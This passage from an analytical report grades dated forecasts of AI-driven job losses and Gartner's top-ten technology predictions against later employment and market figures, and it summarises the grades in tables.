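Some forecasters went further than Frey and Osborne and named both a number of jobs and a year. A deadline makes a claim easier to test, but statistics offices don't record how many jobs machines have taken over. A prediction about jobs lost to AI can therefore be tested only if the loss would be large enough to show in overall employment figures. Several of the best-known predictions were too small for that, and others were hedged with "could" or "may".

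### Gartner's one in three

In October 2014 Peter Sondergaard, Gartner's head of research, told the firm's conference that by 2025 a third of all jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines". *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025* (Barajas, 2014), a report for the US broadcaster PBS, quoted the prediction and gave his reason, that new digital businesses need less labour.

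Gartner began to soften the claim at the same event. According to Channel Daily News (2014), the firm said smart machines would "not replace humans" because people would still have to steer. But Reason quoted another Gartner analyst, Andrea Di Maio, as certain that new jobs would appear but unsure how many old ones automation would destroy.

Four months later, Sondergaard gave a different version in Dublin. In Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015), he saw a "high likelihood" that a third of knowledge workers' jobs would disappear by 2025, with new jobs appearing as well. This version covers fewer people, but "disappear" is more definite than "converted".

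Both versions of the prediction were wrong. US employers had about 139 million people on their payrolls in 2014 and about 158 million in 2025. New jobs can hide lost ones, but if a third of the 2014 jobs, or 46 million, had disappeared, the economy would have needed about 65 million new ones in 11 years to reach 158 million. US management and professional jobs, which include most knowledge work, grew by more than a fifth over the same period.

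Gartner had changed its view by 2025, when the prediction fell due. That October it predicted that AI's effect on global jobs would be "neutral through 2026" (Gartner, 2025).

### Gartner's figures for 2020

The change had started much earlier, in December 2017, when Gartner (2017) forecast that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 while eliminating 1.8 million, and that the net gain would reach two million in 2025. Gartner's Svetlana Sicular said that most "calamitous warnings of job losses" confused AI with automation, although Gartner had issued one of the most famous warnings itself.

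*Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip*, from the rival analyst firm Horses for Sources, pointed out that Gartner hadn't given a single real example of the new work. Gartner's main example was shops that would automate checkouts and spend part of the savings on training the remaining staff, which suggests fewer jobs.

The two published versions of the forecast also differ on when AI eliminates the 1.8 million jobs. The date is 2020 in the press release, but by 2019 in the version that The Hindu reported from Gartner's top-ten list, where the jobs created in 2020 make up the deficit.

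Nobody could check which version is right, because the predicted changes are too small to observe. The net gain of 500,000 jobs is about 0.015% of the world's 3.3 billion workers. The 1.8 million losses worldwide are about as many as US employers laid off in an average month of 2019. The grade for both the 2020 and 2025 figures is "too vague to score". Gartner (2026) now expects AI to start creating more jobs than it eliminates in 2028, eight years later than it forecast in 2017.

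### Forrester's 6% and 7%

Forrester, another research firm that advises businesses on technology, forecast in *Robots Won't Steal All The Jobs*, from August 2015, that automation would remove 16% of US jobs by 2025 and create the equivalent of 9%, for a net loss of 7%. Forrester's *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025* repeats these percentages but puts the number of new jobs at 8.9 million, which was about 6% of US jobs at the time, not 9%.

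In September 2016 Forrester published a second forecast, of a 6% loss by 2021. This was also a net figure, with 11% of jobs lost and 5% gained, according to CIO Dive. Within about a year, Forrester had moved most of its forecast ten-year loss into the first half of the decade. The wording was also confusing, because in The Next Web's *Robots will ‘steal’ six percent of US jobs by 2021, report suggests* (2016), Forrester's Brian Hopkins writes that by 2021 "a disruptive tidal wave will begin", which dates the start of the losses, not their completion.

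Six per cent of US jobs in 2016 was about nine million. By December 2021 employers had about four million more people on their payrolls than when Forrester made the forecast. Job growth elsewhere could in principle have made up for nine million jobs lost to AI, but that would be hard to reconcile with the 3.9% unemployment and more than 11 million vacancies at the time. Forrester's figure for 2025 was further off, since US employment grew by about 12% between 2015 and 2025.

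Forrester also forecast that machines and customer self-service would take over 25% of all job tasks by 2019. Nobody measures that share, so the forecast can't be checked.

### How an employer survey becomes a world total

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos, asked large employers what they expected and scaled up the answers. *The Future of Jobs Report*, published in January 2016, estimated that "disruptive labour market changes" would eliminate 7.1 million jobs and create 2 million between 2015 and 2020, a net loss of 5.1 million.

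The Forum approached 2,450 companies, mostly the largest employers in each industry and country, and 371 replied. Their heads of personnel and strategy said how they expected employment in particular occupations to change by 2020. The Forum turned the answers into growth rates and averaged them for each broad family of jobs, giving more weight to the occupations mentioned most often. It then multiplied each family's rate by the number of people working in that family across the countries it covered.

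Office and administrative jobs account for two thirds of the losses. The average rate for them was −4.91%, and the Forum counted 96.9 million such workers:

$$96.9 \text{ million} \times 4.91\% = 4.76 \text{ million jobs lost}$$

The Forum published exactly that figure, and the same multiplication reproduces its figures for the other job families. However, the Forum's appendix describes the rates as annual and compounding. A fall of 4.91% a year for five years would remove 22% of the jobs, or about 21.6 million. If every family's rate is annual, the net loss is about 23 million instead of 5.1 million. Either the 5.1 million covers only one year of the five-year forecast, or the rates were five-year changes that the Forum mislabelled.

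The total also covered only about 516 million workers, or roughly 18% of the world's workforce. The Forum left out China's 770 million workers because their data were not comparable. Its published totals cover 12 of 19 job families and omit farming, hospitality, transport and health care. The same executives expected modest growth in most industries. Without office work, the job family they were most pessimistic about, the predicted net loss would have been about 0.4 million instead of 5.1 million.

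AI had little to do with the forecast, which covered every cause of job change the executives foresaw, including cloud computing, climate change and political instability. Only 7% of respondents named AI among the top trends affecting their industry, and the Forum concluded that the executives didn't expect it to advance enough by 2020 to affect employment widely.

The World Economic Forum acknowledged these limits in its appendix, where it called its job totals illustrative and hoped to be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong". Its press office was less careful, and *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) put the illustrative total in the headline.

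Two years later, a new survey predicted a net gain in jobs instead of a net loss. In the World Economic Forum's *Preparing the Future Workforce*, the introduction to its 2018 report, 313 companies with 15 million employees expected declining roles to fall from 31% to 21% of their workforce by 2022, and emerging roles to rise from 16% to 27%. Within the sample, this meant 0.98 million jobs lost and 1.74 million gained. The Forum then estimated how much of the non-farm employment in the International Labour Organization's figures was in large firms and applied the shares to it, which gave 75 million jobs lost and 133 million gained.

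Each job in the survey therefore stood for about 76 jobs elsewhere. The estimate assumes that companies that did not answer, many of them in countries outside the survey, would change in the same way as those that did. The Forum presented these figures as one of a range of estimates and said the jobs "may" disappear or emerge.

The Forum's forecast changed from a net loss of 5 million jobs in the 2016 edition to a net gain of 58 million in the 2018 edition. The two editions covered different groups of workers and used different methods, so the change is weak evidence of what happened between those years. Both forecasts are too vague to score, because the Forum wrote that trends "could" eliminate 5.1 million jobs and that 75 million "may" be lost.

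### Why nobody counts the jobs that machines take

Even without the hedges, there would be no figure to compare with the 75 million. Official surveys record hires, resignations and layoffs, but not what caused them. A company that installs software to do the work of ten clerks may dismiss them, move them to other work, or not replace those who leave. If it cuts the ten jobs and hires ten delivery drivers in the same year, its total number of employees doesn't change. Job gains are just as hard to attribute. An online shop's new warehouse jobs might count as created by software, cheap credit, or customers who stopped going to shops.

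The closest thing to a count of jobs lost to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and records the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts. In 2025 employers blamed AI for about 55,000 cuts, less than 5% of those announced. This figure could be too low, because companies can stop hiring without announcing cuts, or too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales.

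### The pandemic

Covid-19 arrived just before the forecasts for 2020, 2021 and 2022 fell due. The International Labour Organization estimated that world employment was 114 million lower in 2020 than in 2019. If the Forum's 2016 figure is read as a forecast of total employment, it was right that employment would fall, but the actual loss was more than twenty times larger and happened for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

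The pandemic made predictions of job losses more likely to come true and predictions of gains less likely. In April 2020 US employment fell to about 130 million, well below the level implied by Forrester's 6%, but it recovered so quickly that Forrester's forecast still failed. Gartner had predicted gains for 2020 and the Forum for 2022, but those predictions are unscorable for reasons unrelated to the pandemic, so it doesn't change any of the grades.

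### The experts Pew and Elon asked

Between November 2013 and January 2014 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no, according to Elon University's *The 2014 Survey* (2014). Respondents chose whether to take part, and Elon University warns that they don't represent experts in general.

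The question didn't specify how large a net job loss had to be, so a literal answer depends on whether AI's net effect on jobs was above or below zero, which nobody measures. But the people who said yes mostly had large losses in mind. Elon University summarises their view as significant numbers of displaced workers, and many of them feared masses of unemployable people. A fair test is whether AI had caused a net loss large enough to show in national employment figures by the end of 2025. It had not, so the 52% who said no were right.

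Some of them were right for reasons that now look weak. The Microsoft researcher Jonathan Grudin expected new work to appear because plenty of things need doing. David Clark of MIT thought the technology would develop too slowly, and that autonomous devices would not be truly autonomous within 12 years. Jari Arkko, who chaired the body that sets internet standards, expected large-scale deployment to take a long time. Arkko's reasoning best fits what happened, since some systems did become capable of working alone while employment kept growing.

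The journalist John Markoff objected that the question had no option for "too hard to predict". The 52 to 48 split is close to that answer. Opinions in Pew Research Center's *Future of jobs* were also divided on driverless cars. Google's Vint Cerf thought they were very likely by 2025, while an unnamed business professor thought they would not come into use.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group had won the ImageNet competition four years earlier, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that "it might be ten". Data Skeptic includes the ten-year qualification, which many retellings omit.

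The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans without human help from Hinton's recommendation to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on their other work and on hospitals, regulators and insurers.

The prediction missed its five-year date. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that most radiology software looks for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover a day's work. The added remark about ten years was qualified with "might", so it doesn't count as a separate prediction.

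Following the recommendation would have worsened the shortage of radiologists. Hospitals were still short of them in 2022, although the number practising had grown 12% since 2010, to 38,306. US radiology residencies, the hospital posts in which doctors train for the specialty, rose from 1,090 places in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, according to a Yale study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Even at the 2010 level, ten years of intakes comes to 10,900 doctors, more than a quarter of the radiologists practising in 2022.

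Other counts are lower but support the same conclusion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 31,960 radiologist jobs in May 2023, and Arizona State University's *Radiologists* gives about 32,450 and projects 5.2% growth by 2035. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* expects the shortage to last for decades if nobody acts, because demand for scans will grow about as fast as the workforce.

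Interpreting images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to the account Gans cites, and the rest goes to tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Rules and liability also slow automation. A company that retrains its model needs new regulatory approval, and insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program can harm many patients.

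Radiologists' jobs looked like the clearest target for AI, so Gans takes their good fortune as evidence that other jobs are safer than people fear. The argument is persuasive for jobs that combine many tasks, but weaker for jobs such as customer support, where no regulator approves the software and mistakes are rarely fatal.

In 2025, Hinton conceded that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and said he had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he says he was off by about a factor of three, which would move the date from 2021 to about 2031.

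### Bank staff

In 2017 an interviewer asked John Cryan, then chief executive of Deutsche Bank, whether robots would take half of the bank's nearly 100,000 jobs. Cryan answered "Some big number definitely" (finews.asia, *John Cryan*) but gave no date, so this wasn't a prediction for a set year. In DW's *Deutsche Bank boss hints at job losses* (2017), Cryan compares the bank's 97,000 staff with most big rivals, which had about half as many. This suggests that Cryan was thinking about costs as much as machine learning. After Cryan left, the bank set a target of 74,000 staff by 2022 and missed it. It still had about 90,000 at the end of 2024.

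Two other former bank chiefs did give dates. Antony Jenkins, who had run Barclays, said in November 2015 that the number of staff and branches in financial services might fall by as much as 50% within ten years, and by at least 20% in a milder scenario. The 20% figure is definite enough to check, and it was wrong for staff. Employment in finance and insurance was roughly flat in Britain over the decade and grew by about a tenth in the US. Jenkins was right about branches in Britain, where banks closed more than half.

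In September 2017 Vikram Pandit, formerly of Citigroup, said that technology could remove 30% of banking jobs within five years. Because he said "could", the prediction can't be judged right or wrong, but no such fall happened in the US, where insured banks had about 2.1 million staff in both 2017 and 2022. The number of US bank tellers did fall, from about 500,000 in 2015 to about 350,000 in 2023, as customers switched to mobile banking.

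### Truck drivers and Kai-Fu Lee's 40%

Truck driving was the standard example of a job that automation would eliminate. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, told Pew and Elon University that widespread driverless vehicles would mean the "immediate end" of taxi and truck drivers, and Hopkins listed transport among the sectors AI would hit hardest by 2021. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, estimated that driverless trucks could make up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million trucking jobs in the US and Europe redundant by 2030. The words "could" and "up to" make that estimate impossible to score.

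The US had about 1.6 million heavy-truck drivers in 2014 and nearly 2.1 million in 2024. Boyd's claim depended on widespread use, which hasn't happened, so the growth doesn't refute it. But the forecast would have been poor career advice for someone choosing a job in 2014.

Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who previously ran Google's business in China, made two kinds of claim. In the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Lee estimated that within ten to twenty years machines would be technically capable of automating 40 to 50% of US jobs. Like Frey and Osborne's figure, this is an estimate of jobs at risk. On the US television programme *60 Minutes* in January 2019, Lee predicted that AI would displace about 40% of the world's jobs in 15 years, which means by 2034. About half that time has passed and world employment is higher than in 2019, so nearly all of the displacement would have to come in the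 second half.

### Were the losses only late?

Defenders of these forecasts can argue that the job losses are still coming, only later than predicted. AI systems improved greatly after 2022, so earlier employment figures can't show whether this is true, and studies from 2026 are a better test.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote one of the books from which Handel took the list of threatened occupations, so the result does not come from a sceptic. Americans of that age hold about 12 million jobs. If two in five are in the most exposed occupations, a 19% gap is roughly 900,000 jobs, or 0.6% of US employment, compared with the net loss of 7% that Forrester had forecast.

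The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, also found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Evidence of an effect is weaker still in Canada. Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence of a substantial effect on hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak economy or higher interest rates might explain much of the decline.

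These results partly support the defence. If AI is now eliminating jobs, it is mainly by reducing entry-level office hiring, and Sondergaard's 2015 focus on knowledge work looks more accurate than the many warnings about drivers. US office and administrative support jobs, which the World Economic Forum had expected to shrink most, fell from about 19.5 million in 2019 to a little over 18 million in 2024.

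These predictions still don't qualify as "met late", because no study finds a net loss anywhere near 6% or 7% of jobs, let alone a third. A forecaster who says a prediction is late also needs to give a new date, and Hinton's factor of three comes close to being one.

| Source | Date made | Claim | Date due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University and Pew Research Center, majority of experts | 2014 | AI and robots will not displace more jobs than they create | 2025 | No net loss visible in employment figures | Met |
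| Gartner (Sondergaard) | 2014 | One in three jobs converted to software, robots and smart machines; narrowed in 2015 to a third of knowledge-worker jobs | 2025 | US jobs up about 14%, 2014–25 | Missed |
| Forrester | 2015 | 25% of job tasks taken over | 2019 | No measure of tasks taken over | Too vague to score |
| Forrester | 2015 | Net loss of 7% of US jobs | 2025 | US jobs up about 12%, 2015–25 | Missed |
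| Jenkins | 2015 | At least 20% fewer financial-services staff | 2025 | Roughly flat in Britain, up about a tenth in the US | Missed |
| World Economic Forum | 2016 | 7.1 million jobs lost and 2 million gained | 2020 | No count of jobs lost to these causes | Too vague to score |
| Forrester | 2016 | Net loss of 6% of US jobs | 2021 | US jobs up about 3%, 2016–21 | Missed |
| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists | 2021 | Hinton conceded the timing was wrong | Missed |
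| Pandit | 2017 | 30% of banking jobs could go | 2022 | US bank staff about 2.1 million in 2017 and 2022 | Too vague to score |
| International Transport Forum | 2017 | Up to 4.4 million trucking jobs redundant | 2030 | US heavy-truck drivers up from 1.6 million (2014) to nearly 2.1 million (2024) | Too vague to score |
| Gartner | 2017 | AI creates 2.3 million jobs and eliminates 1.8 million | 2020 | No count of either | Too vague to score |
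| Gartner | 2017 | Two million net new jobs from AI | 2025 | No count; Gartner called the effect neutral in 2025 | Too vague to score |
| World Economic Forum | 2018 | 75 million jobs lost and 133 million gained | 2022 | No count of either | Too vague to score |
| Lee | 2018 | 40–50% of US jobs technically automatable | 2028–38 | No count of automatable jobs | Too vague to score |
| Lee | 2019 | About 40% of the world's jobs displaced | 2034 | World employment higher than in 2019 | Not yet due |

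## Gartner's yearly lists of dated predictions

Gartner publishes a list of ten dated predictions every October. These lists are a fairer test of the firm than its headlines because journalists don't choose what goes on them, whereas Sondergaard's claim about one job in three became famous because reporters picked it out of a speech. The lists from 2014 to 2017 contain 40 predictions. Sixteen are about AI, automation or software that acts for people, and the rest cover subjects such as 3D printing, fitness trackers and blockchain currencies. Of the sixteen, two came true on time, one came true about six years late, six were wrong and seven are too vague to score.

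### How Gartner makes a list

Analysts across Gartner submit their strongest predictions, and the firm picks ten for relevance, impact and audience appeal. Likelihood of coming true is not one of the criteria. Gartner also wanted the ten to "compel readers to action" and to be clear to an average reader of *The Wall Street Journal*. Gammage, Plummer and colleagues (2010) had already used the same three criteria to choose from more than 100 candidates for *Gartner’s Top Predictions for IT Organizations and Users, 2011 and Beyond*. Daryl Plummer later presented the lists of 2014 to 2017.

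Gartner picks its top ten predictions for impact and appeal, which favours surprising claims, and these come true less often than dull ones. *100 Data and Analytics Predictions Through 2021* (Laney and Jain, 2017) collects more than 100 of Gartner's predictions in one field, many of them modest. One, which didn't make the top ten in 2016 or 2017, was that machine learning would be a $10 billion market for chipmakers by 2020. That looks about right, since Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in $6.7 billion in the year to January 2021.

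The conference slides of Holincheck (2002), *HCM, ERM and B2E Scenario*, usually gave predictions a probability of 0.7. By 2014 Gartner no longer gave probabilities, and in that year's report it instead advised readers to treat longer-range predictions as less likely. The results fit that advice, though there were very few cases. All three scorable predictions with four or five years to run were wrong, while two of the six with three years or less came true.

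The other substitute was the "near-term flag", a smaller prediction due within a year or two that was meant to show whether the main one was on course. Some flags were no help. The flag for a prediction about shopping by digital assistants was that 2.5% of mobile users would trust an assistant with $50 a year, which only restated the prediction. Another was that more than 80% of venture capital funds would use AI to evaluate investments by 2017. In 2021 Gartner itself put AI's share of venture capital decisions at under 5%.

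Gartner wrote "by year-end 2018" for some predictions and "by 2018" for others on the same list, so "by 2018" may have meant the start of that year. Each prediction below is graded as if its deadline were the end of the year. The stricter reading would not change any grade.

### Fewer workers and robot managers

The first prediction on Gartner's 2014 list was that by 2018 digital business would need 50% fewer "business process workers" and 500% more people in key digital jobs, "compared with traditional models". As a forecast about the whole economy, this was wrong, since US employers had about as many office and administrative workers in 2018 as in 2014. Gartner had advised delivery drivers to retrain for trades such as plumbing, but their number grew.

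But the words "compared with traditional models" also allow a comparison between two kinds of company. In 2014, a film-streaming service already needed far fewer clerks than a chain of video shops. On one fair reading the prediction is wrong, and on another it was true before Gartner published it, so the grade is "too vague to score".

The prediction that smart machines and standardised services would cut the cost of business operations by 30% by 2018 has a similar problem. The headline covers business operations in general, but in the analysis Gartner expected the saving only in "many types" of them. Its main evidence was a US media company that had cut one customer-service team from 76 people to 32 in three months, while the time to resolve a problem fell from 18.2 minutes to 4.5. Some savings on this scale therefore already existed, but costs across the economy did not go on to fall by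 anything like 30%.

Gartner (2015) did better with the claim that a "robo-boss" would supervise more than three million workers by 2018. Gartner used the term for software that tracks output and customer ratings and makes decisions that once needed a human manager. Ride-hailing apps do this when they assign rides, set fares, collect ratings and cut off drivers whose ratings fall too low. Uber had 3.9 million drivers at the end of 2018, so the grade is "met".

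The worldwide total had probably passed three million by the time Gartner made the prediction, which makes the hit less impressive. Didi, Uber's Chinese counterpart, had about 14 million registered drivers by May 2016, though most of them may have driven rarely. The prediction would be a miss if only employees with no human manager counted.

### Machine-written business content

Gartner also predicted in its 2015 list that machines would write 20% of business content by 2018. Its examples were shareholder reports, legal documents, market reports, press releases, articles and white papers, so the prediction did not cover automatic order confirmations. If every one of those had counted, machines would have passed 20% long before.

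In 2018 machines wrote very little business content. The best-known example was the Associated Press, which used software to produce more than 3,000 short reports on company earnings each quarter. Such programs put figures into sentence templates, so they worked only for similar stories based on well-organized data and could not have written a white paper.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, removed that limit. Stanford researchers estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially edited up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. Their estimates for job advertisements were lower, but use has grown a great deal since then, and the models' share of all business writing has very probably passed 20%. The grade is "met late", by about six years.

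It is the only one of the sixteen predictions that clearly came true late. Gartner was right about the outcome but wrongly expected it to come from better versions of the tools that turned data into sentences. A company that had bought those tools in 2015 because of the forecast would have had to replace them.

### Software agents and digital assistants

Gartner was least accurate about software that acts on people's behalf. In 2015 it predicted that autonomous software agents "outside of human control" would take part in 5% of economic transactions by 2020. Under a loose definition this was already true, because trading programs took part in most US share deals and software checked nearly every card payment for fraud.

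Gartner excluded existing agents, which it described as automated but not autonomous because people controlled the systems around them. The new agents would hold money themselves and run on blockchains, which are shared transaction records that no single company controls. The claim can therefore be tested against blockchain traffic. Ethereum, the main blockchain for such programs, handled about a million transactions a day in 2020, while Visa alone handled more than 380 million. Even if programs had initiated every Ethereum transaction, the total would have been about 0.3% of Visa's and a smaller share of all the world's payments, so the grade is "missed".

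In 2014, Gartner predicted that mobile assistants would make more than $2 billion of purchases by themselves in 2016. It assumed that 2.5% of mobile users would each let an assistant spend $50 a year. A $2 billion total therefore implies 40 million such users out of 1.6 billion, but Gartner gave no evidence for the 2.5%. It also noted that Siri, Google Now and Cortana could not yet buy anything autonomously, and they still couldn't at the end of 2016. Even with the checkout feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, buyers had to confirm each order.

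Gartner predicted that in 2020 smart agents would "facilitate" 40% of mobile interactions and a "postapp era" would begin to dominate. The first claim is hard to check because "facilitate" is vague. The true share may be close to 100% if a keyboard that suggests the next word counts, but it was small if the user has to talk to an assistant. The prediction as a whole was wrong, because people downloaded a record 218 billion apps in 2020. Gartner's analysts had already become more cautious by June 2017, when Laney and Jain expected virtual assistants to handle 20% of smartphone interactions by 2019. That was half the share predicted for just one year later, but Gartner did not correct the older figure in its top-ten list for 2018.

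Gartner (2016) expected people to do 30% of their web browsing without a screen by 2020, thanks to speakers such as Amazon's Echo. In early 2020 only about a quarter of American adults had a smart speaker, and they used it largely for music, weather and timers. The speakers were selling fast when Gartner made the forecast, but Gartner wrongly assumed that people would use them in place of web pages.

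Gartner also wrongly predicted that by the end of 2018, customer-service assistants would recognise people by face and voice across "channels and partners". The technology was close, and in 2019 Google began selling a home display that recognised its owners both ways. But the deployment Gartner described was still far off, because it would have required separate companies to share their customers' biometric data.

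### Claims that could hardly fail

Gartner (2017) correctly predicted that by 2020 AI would be better at making fake images, video and sound than at detecting them. In a 2020 contest run by Facebook, the winning program classified only about 65% of unfamiliar videos correctly. But Plummer had said in the 2017 announcement that detection "currently lags", so Gartner was predicting that an existing gap would persist, which took less foresight than its predictions about agents.

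Other predictions are too vague to test. Gartner said algorithms would "positively alter the behavior" of more than a billion workers by 2020, but not how to measure behaviour or what would count as a positive change. It also expected 45% of the fastest-growing companies to have fewer employees than "instances of smart machines", without explaining what counts as an instance. If each copy of a program counts, a software firm with 999 staff could qualify by running a thousand copies of one program.

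In its 2017 list, Gartner also predicted that brands whose websites supported voice and visual search early would increase their online revenue by 30% by 2021. US online retail sales rose by more than that in 2020 alone because of the pandemic, so a shop could have reached 30% without supporting either kind of search.

Gartner predicted that by 2021 more than half of enterprises would spend more on building chatbots than on traditional mobile apps. The prediction is precise, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two kinds of spending.

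### The hit rate

The last of the sixteen items is the job forecast for 2020, which the previous section's table lists as too vague to score. Two of the nine scorable items (22%) came true on time. If Gartner had been 80% confident in each of the nine, its Brier score would be 0.51. At 70%, the confidence typical of its older slides, the score would be 0.40. Assigning 50% to every item would have given a better score of 0.25.

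The lists also predicted changes too early on subjects other than AI. In 2014 Gartner expected mobile devices to account for half of US online sales by 2017, but estimates for that year range from about a quarter to a third.

Sixteen predictions are a small sample, and a stricter reader who rejected the robo-boss would count only one hit among the nine specific ones. The most generous count accepts all seven vague predictions, because nobody can prove them wrong, and treats the late one as a hit. Gartner then scores 10 out of 16, or 63%.

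### Analysts who grade themselves

That generous figure is close to the scores analyst firms give themselves. According to Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?*, Gartner reviewed 400 of its 1992 planning assumptions in 1997 and judged 71% of them accurate. Accuracy ranged from 68% for business applications and software development to 73% for computer platforms and operating systems. Gartner took the result as a sign that it had balanced obvious predictions with difficult ones.

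The 71% figure deserves some weight because it covers 400 predictions instead of sixteen, and Gartner admitted errors. For example, it had expected most leading software design tools to support object-oriented programming, a way of building programs from reusable parts, by 1994, but most did not until 1998. If the 1992 assumptions carried probabilities like those on the 2002 slides, then Gartner usually gave a probability of 0.7 and was right 71% of the time, which is almost perfect calibration.

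But Gartner chose both the predictions and how to interpret them. Computerworld did its own check of forecasts by Gartner and its rival IDC, and found many hard to rate as clear successes or failures because the analysts had worded them so cautiously. It also found that the firms did very well on established technologies such as mainframes and storage, and worse on new or fast-changing ones. Both findings help explain the gap between 71% in 1997 and 22% here. AI was changing fast in 2014, and Gartner picked these items for their appeal, so the lists would probably have scored below the 1992 assumptions under any grader. Still, generous grading alone closes most of the gap.

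In *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, Campbell (2015) put the accuracy of his own firm, Nucleus Research, at 94.2% on 120 predictions over 12 years and challenged Gartner, a larger analyst firm, to publish its own rate. That works out at 113 right and seven wrong, but Campbell did not list the predictions, so nobody can tell how hard they were. In Forrester's *Revisiting Our 2025 Cloud Predictions*, the firm's cloud analyst argues that a perfect score means the forecaster made predictions that were safe or hard to verify.

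Forrester at least publishes some of its misses. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* reports four hits and two misses, but it describes them as "some of" the year's results, so 67% is not Forrester's overall hit rate. Whether a prediction counts as a hit can also depend on the grader. Forrester counted its prediction that the US would not ban TikTok in 2025 as a hit. A law banning the app took effect that January, TikTok went dark for about half a day, and Apple and Google kept it out of their US app stores for almost a month. The ban then went unenforced, so Forrester was right in substance, but a strict grader could have marked it wrong.

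Forrester also counted as a hit the prediction that three in four companies that tried to build ambitious AI agent systems on their own would fail. Its evidence was an MIT report that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, and its own guess that agents were "in the same ballpark". Neither measures the failure rate of companies that built agents alone.

The year before, Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2024?* had counted as correct the prediction that 60% of employees would get training in prompt engineering, the skill of writing good instructions for AI. But the survey it cited covered only information workers, and the 61% who had received training were trained in some use of AI, not necessarily in prompt engineering. Forrester was franker about its boldest AI prediction, a 50% boost to productivity and creative problem-solving, and admitted that enthusiasm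 had clouded its judgment.

When Tech Monitor asked analyst firms how they check their forecasts, Forrester described a yearly post-mortem and Gartner pointed to peer review. Peer reviewers can catch weak reasoning before publication, but they can't know whether a forecast will come true. Greg Morley of United Living, one of the IT chiefs interviewed, wanted to subscribe to an independent review of what the big firms had got right and wrong.

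### One year instead of five

Forrester's predictions ran for about a year, while most of Gartner's ran for three to five. Over a year, most things stay as they are. If a situation has a 10% chance of ending in any given year, a forecast that it will continue has a 90% chance of being right after one year but only 59% after five (0.9⁵). The TikTok prediction was of this kind. Forrester's forecast that the satellite internet service Starlink would double its subscribers to six million extended a trend, since they had also doubled the year before.

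Forecasts of change, by contrast, are more likely to come true with a later deadline, because the change has more time to happen. Gartner's forecast about machine-written business content would have come true with a deadline of 2025. But Gartner gave up this advantage by predicting larger changes for later years, such as those involving 5% of all transactions or 40% of mobile interactions.

Forecasters also learn more from short deadlines. Forrester's analysts start each autumn by reviewing the previous year's list, while Gartner's 2015 analysts had to wait five years to check their prediction about mobile interactions, and the firm published five more lists in the meantime. A firm's one-year hit rate is therefore weak evidence that its forecast for 2030 will be right, and long-range forecasts are the ones that affect investment plans and careers.

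| Source | Date made | Claim | Date due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 2014 | Digital business needs 50% fewer process workers and 500% more key digital staff than traditional models | 2018 | US office jobs about level, 2014–18; no count for "digital business" | Too vague to score |
| Gartner | 2014 | An algorithm conceives a significant, disruptive digital business | 2017 | No known example | Missed |
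| Gartner | 2014 | Smart machines and industrialised services cut the cost of business operations by 30% | 2018 | Individual cases; no overall measure | Too vague to score |
| Gartner | 2014 | Mobile assistants alone carry out over $2 billion of online shopping | 2016 | Leading assistants could not buy on their own | Missed |
| Gartner | 2015 | Machines write 20% of business content | 2018 | Up to 24% of press-release text by late 2024 | Met late |
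| Gartner | 2015 | Software agents outside human control take part in 5% of transactions | 2020 | All Ethereum transactions equalled about 0.3% of Visa's | Missed |
| Gartner | 2015 | A "robo-boss" supervises over 3 million workers | 2018 | Uber alone had 3.9 million drivers | Met |
| Gartner | 2015 | 45% of the fastest-growing companies have more smart machines than employees | 2018 | No definition or count of "instances" | Too vague to score |
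| Gartner | 2015 | Customer assistants recognise people by face and voice across channels and partners | 2018 | No known assistant did both across companies | Missed |
| Gartner | 2015 | Smart agents facilitate 40% of mobile interactions and the post-app era begins to dominate | 2020 | Record 218 billion app downloads | Missed |
| Gartner | 2016 | 30% of web browsing sessions happen without a screen | 2020 | About a quarter of US adults had a smart speaker | Missed |
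| Gartner | 2016 | Algorithms positively alter the behaviour of over 1 billion workers | 2020 | No measure | Too vague to score |
| Gartner | 2017 | Early adopters of voice and visual search raise online revenue by 30% | 2021 | All US online retail grew by more than 30% in 2020 | Too vague to score |
| Gartner | 2017 | AI makes fakes faster than AI can detect them | 2020 | Best program in a 2020 contest about 65% accurate | Met |
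| Gartner | 2017 | Over half of enterprises spend more on bots than on mobile apps | 2021 | No published comparison | Too vague to score |

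## Launch dates that companies gave for self-driving cars

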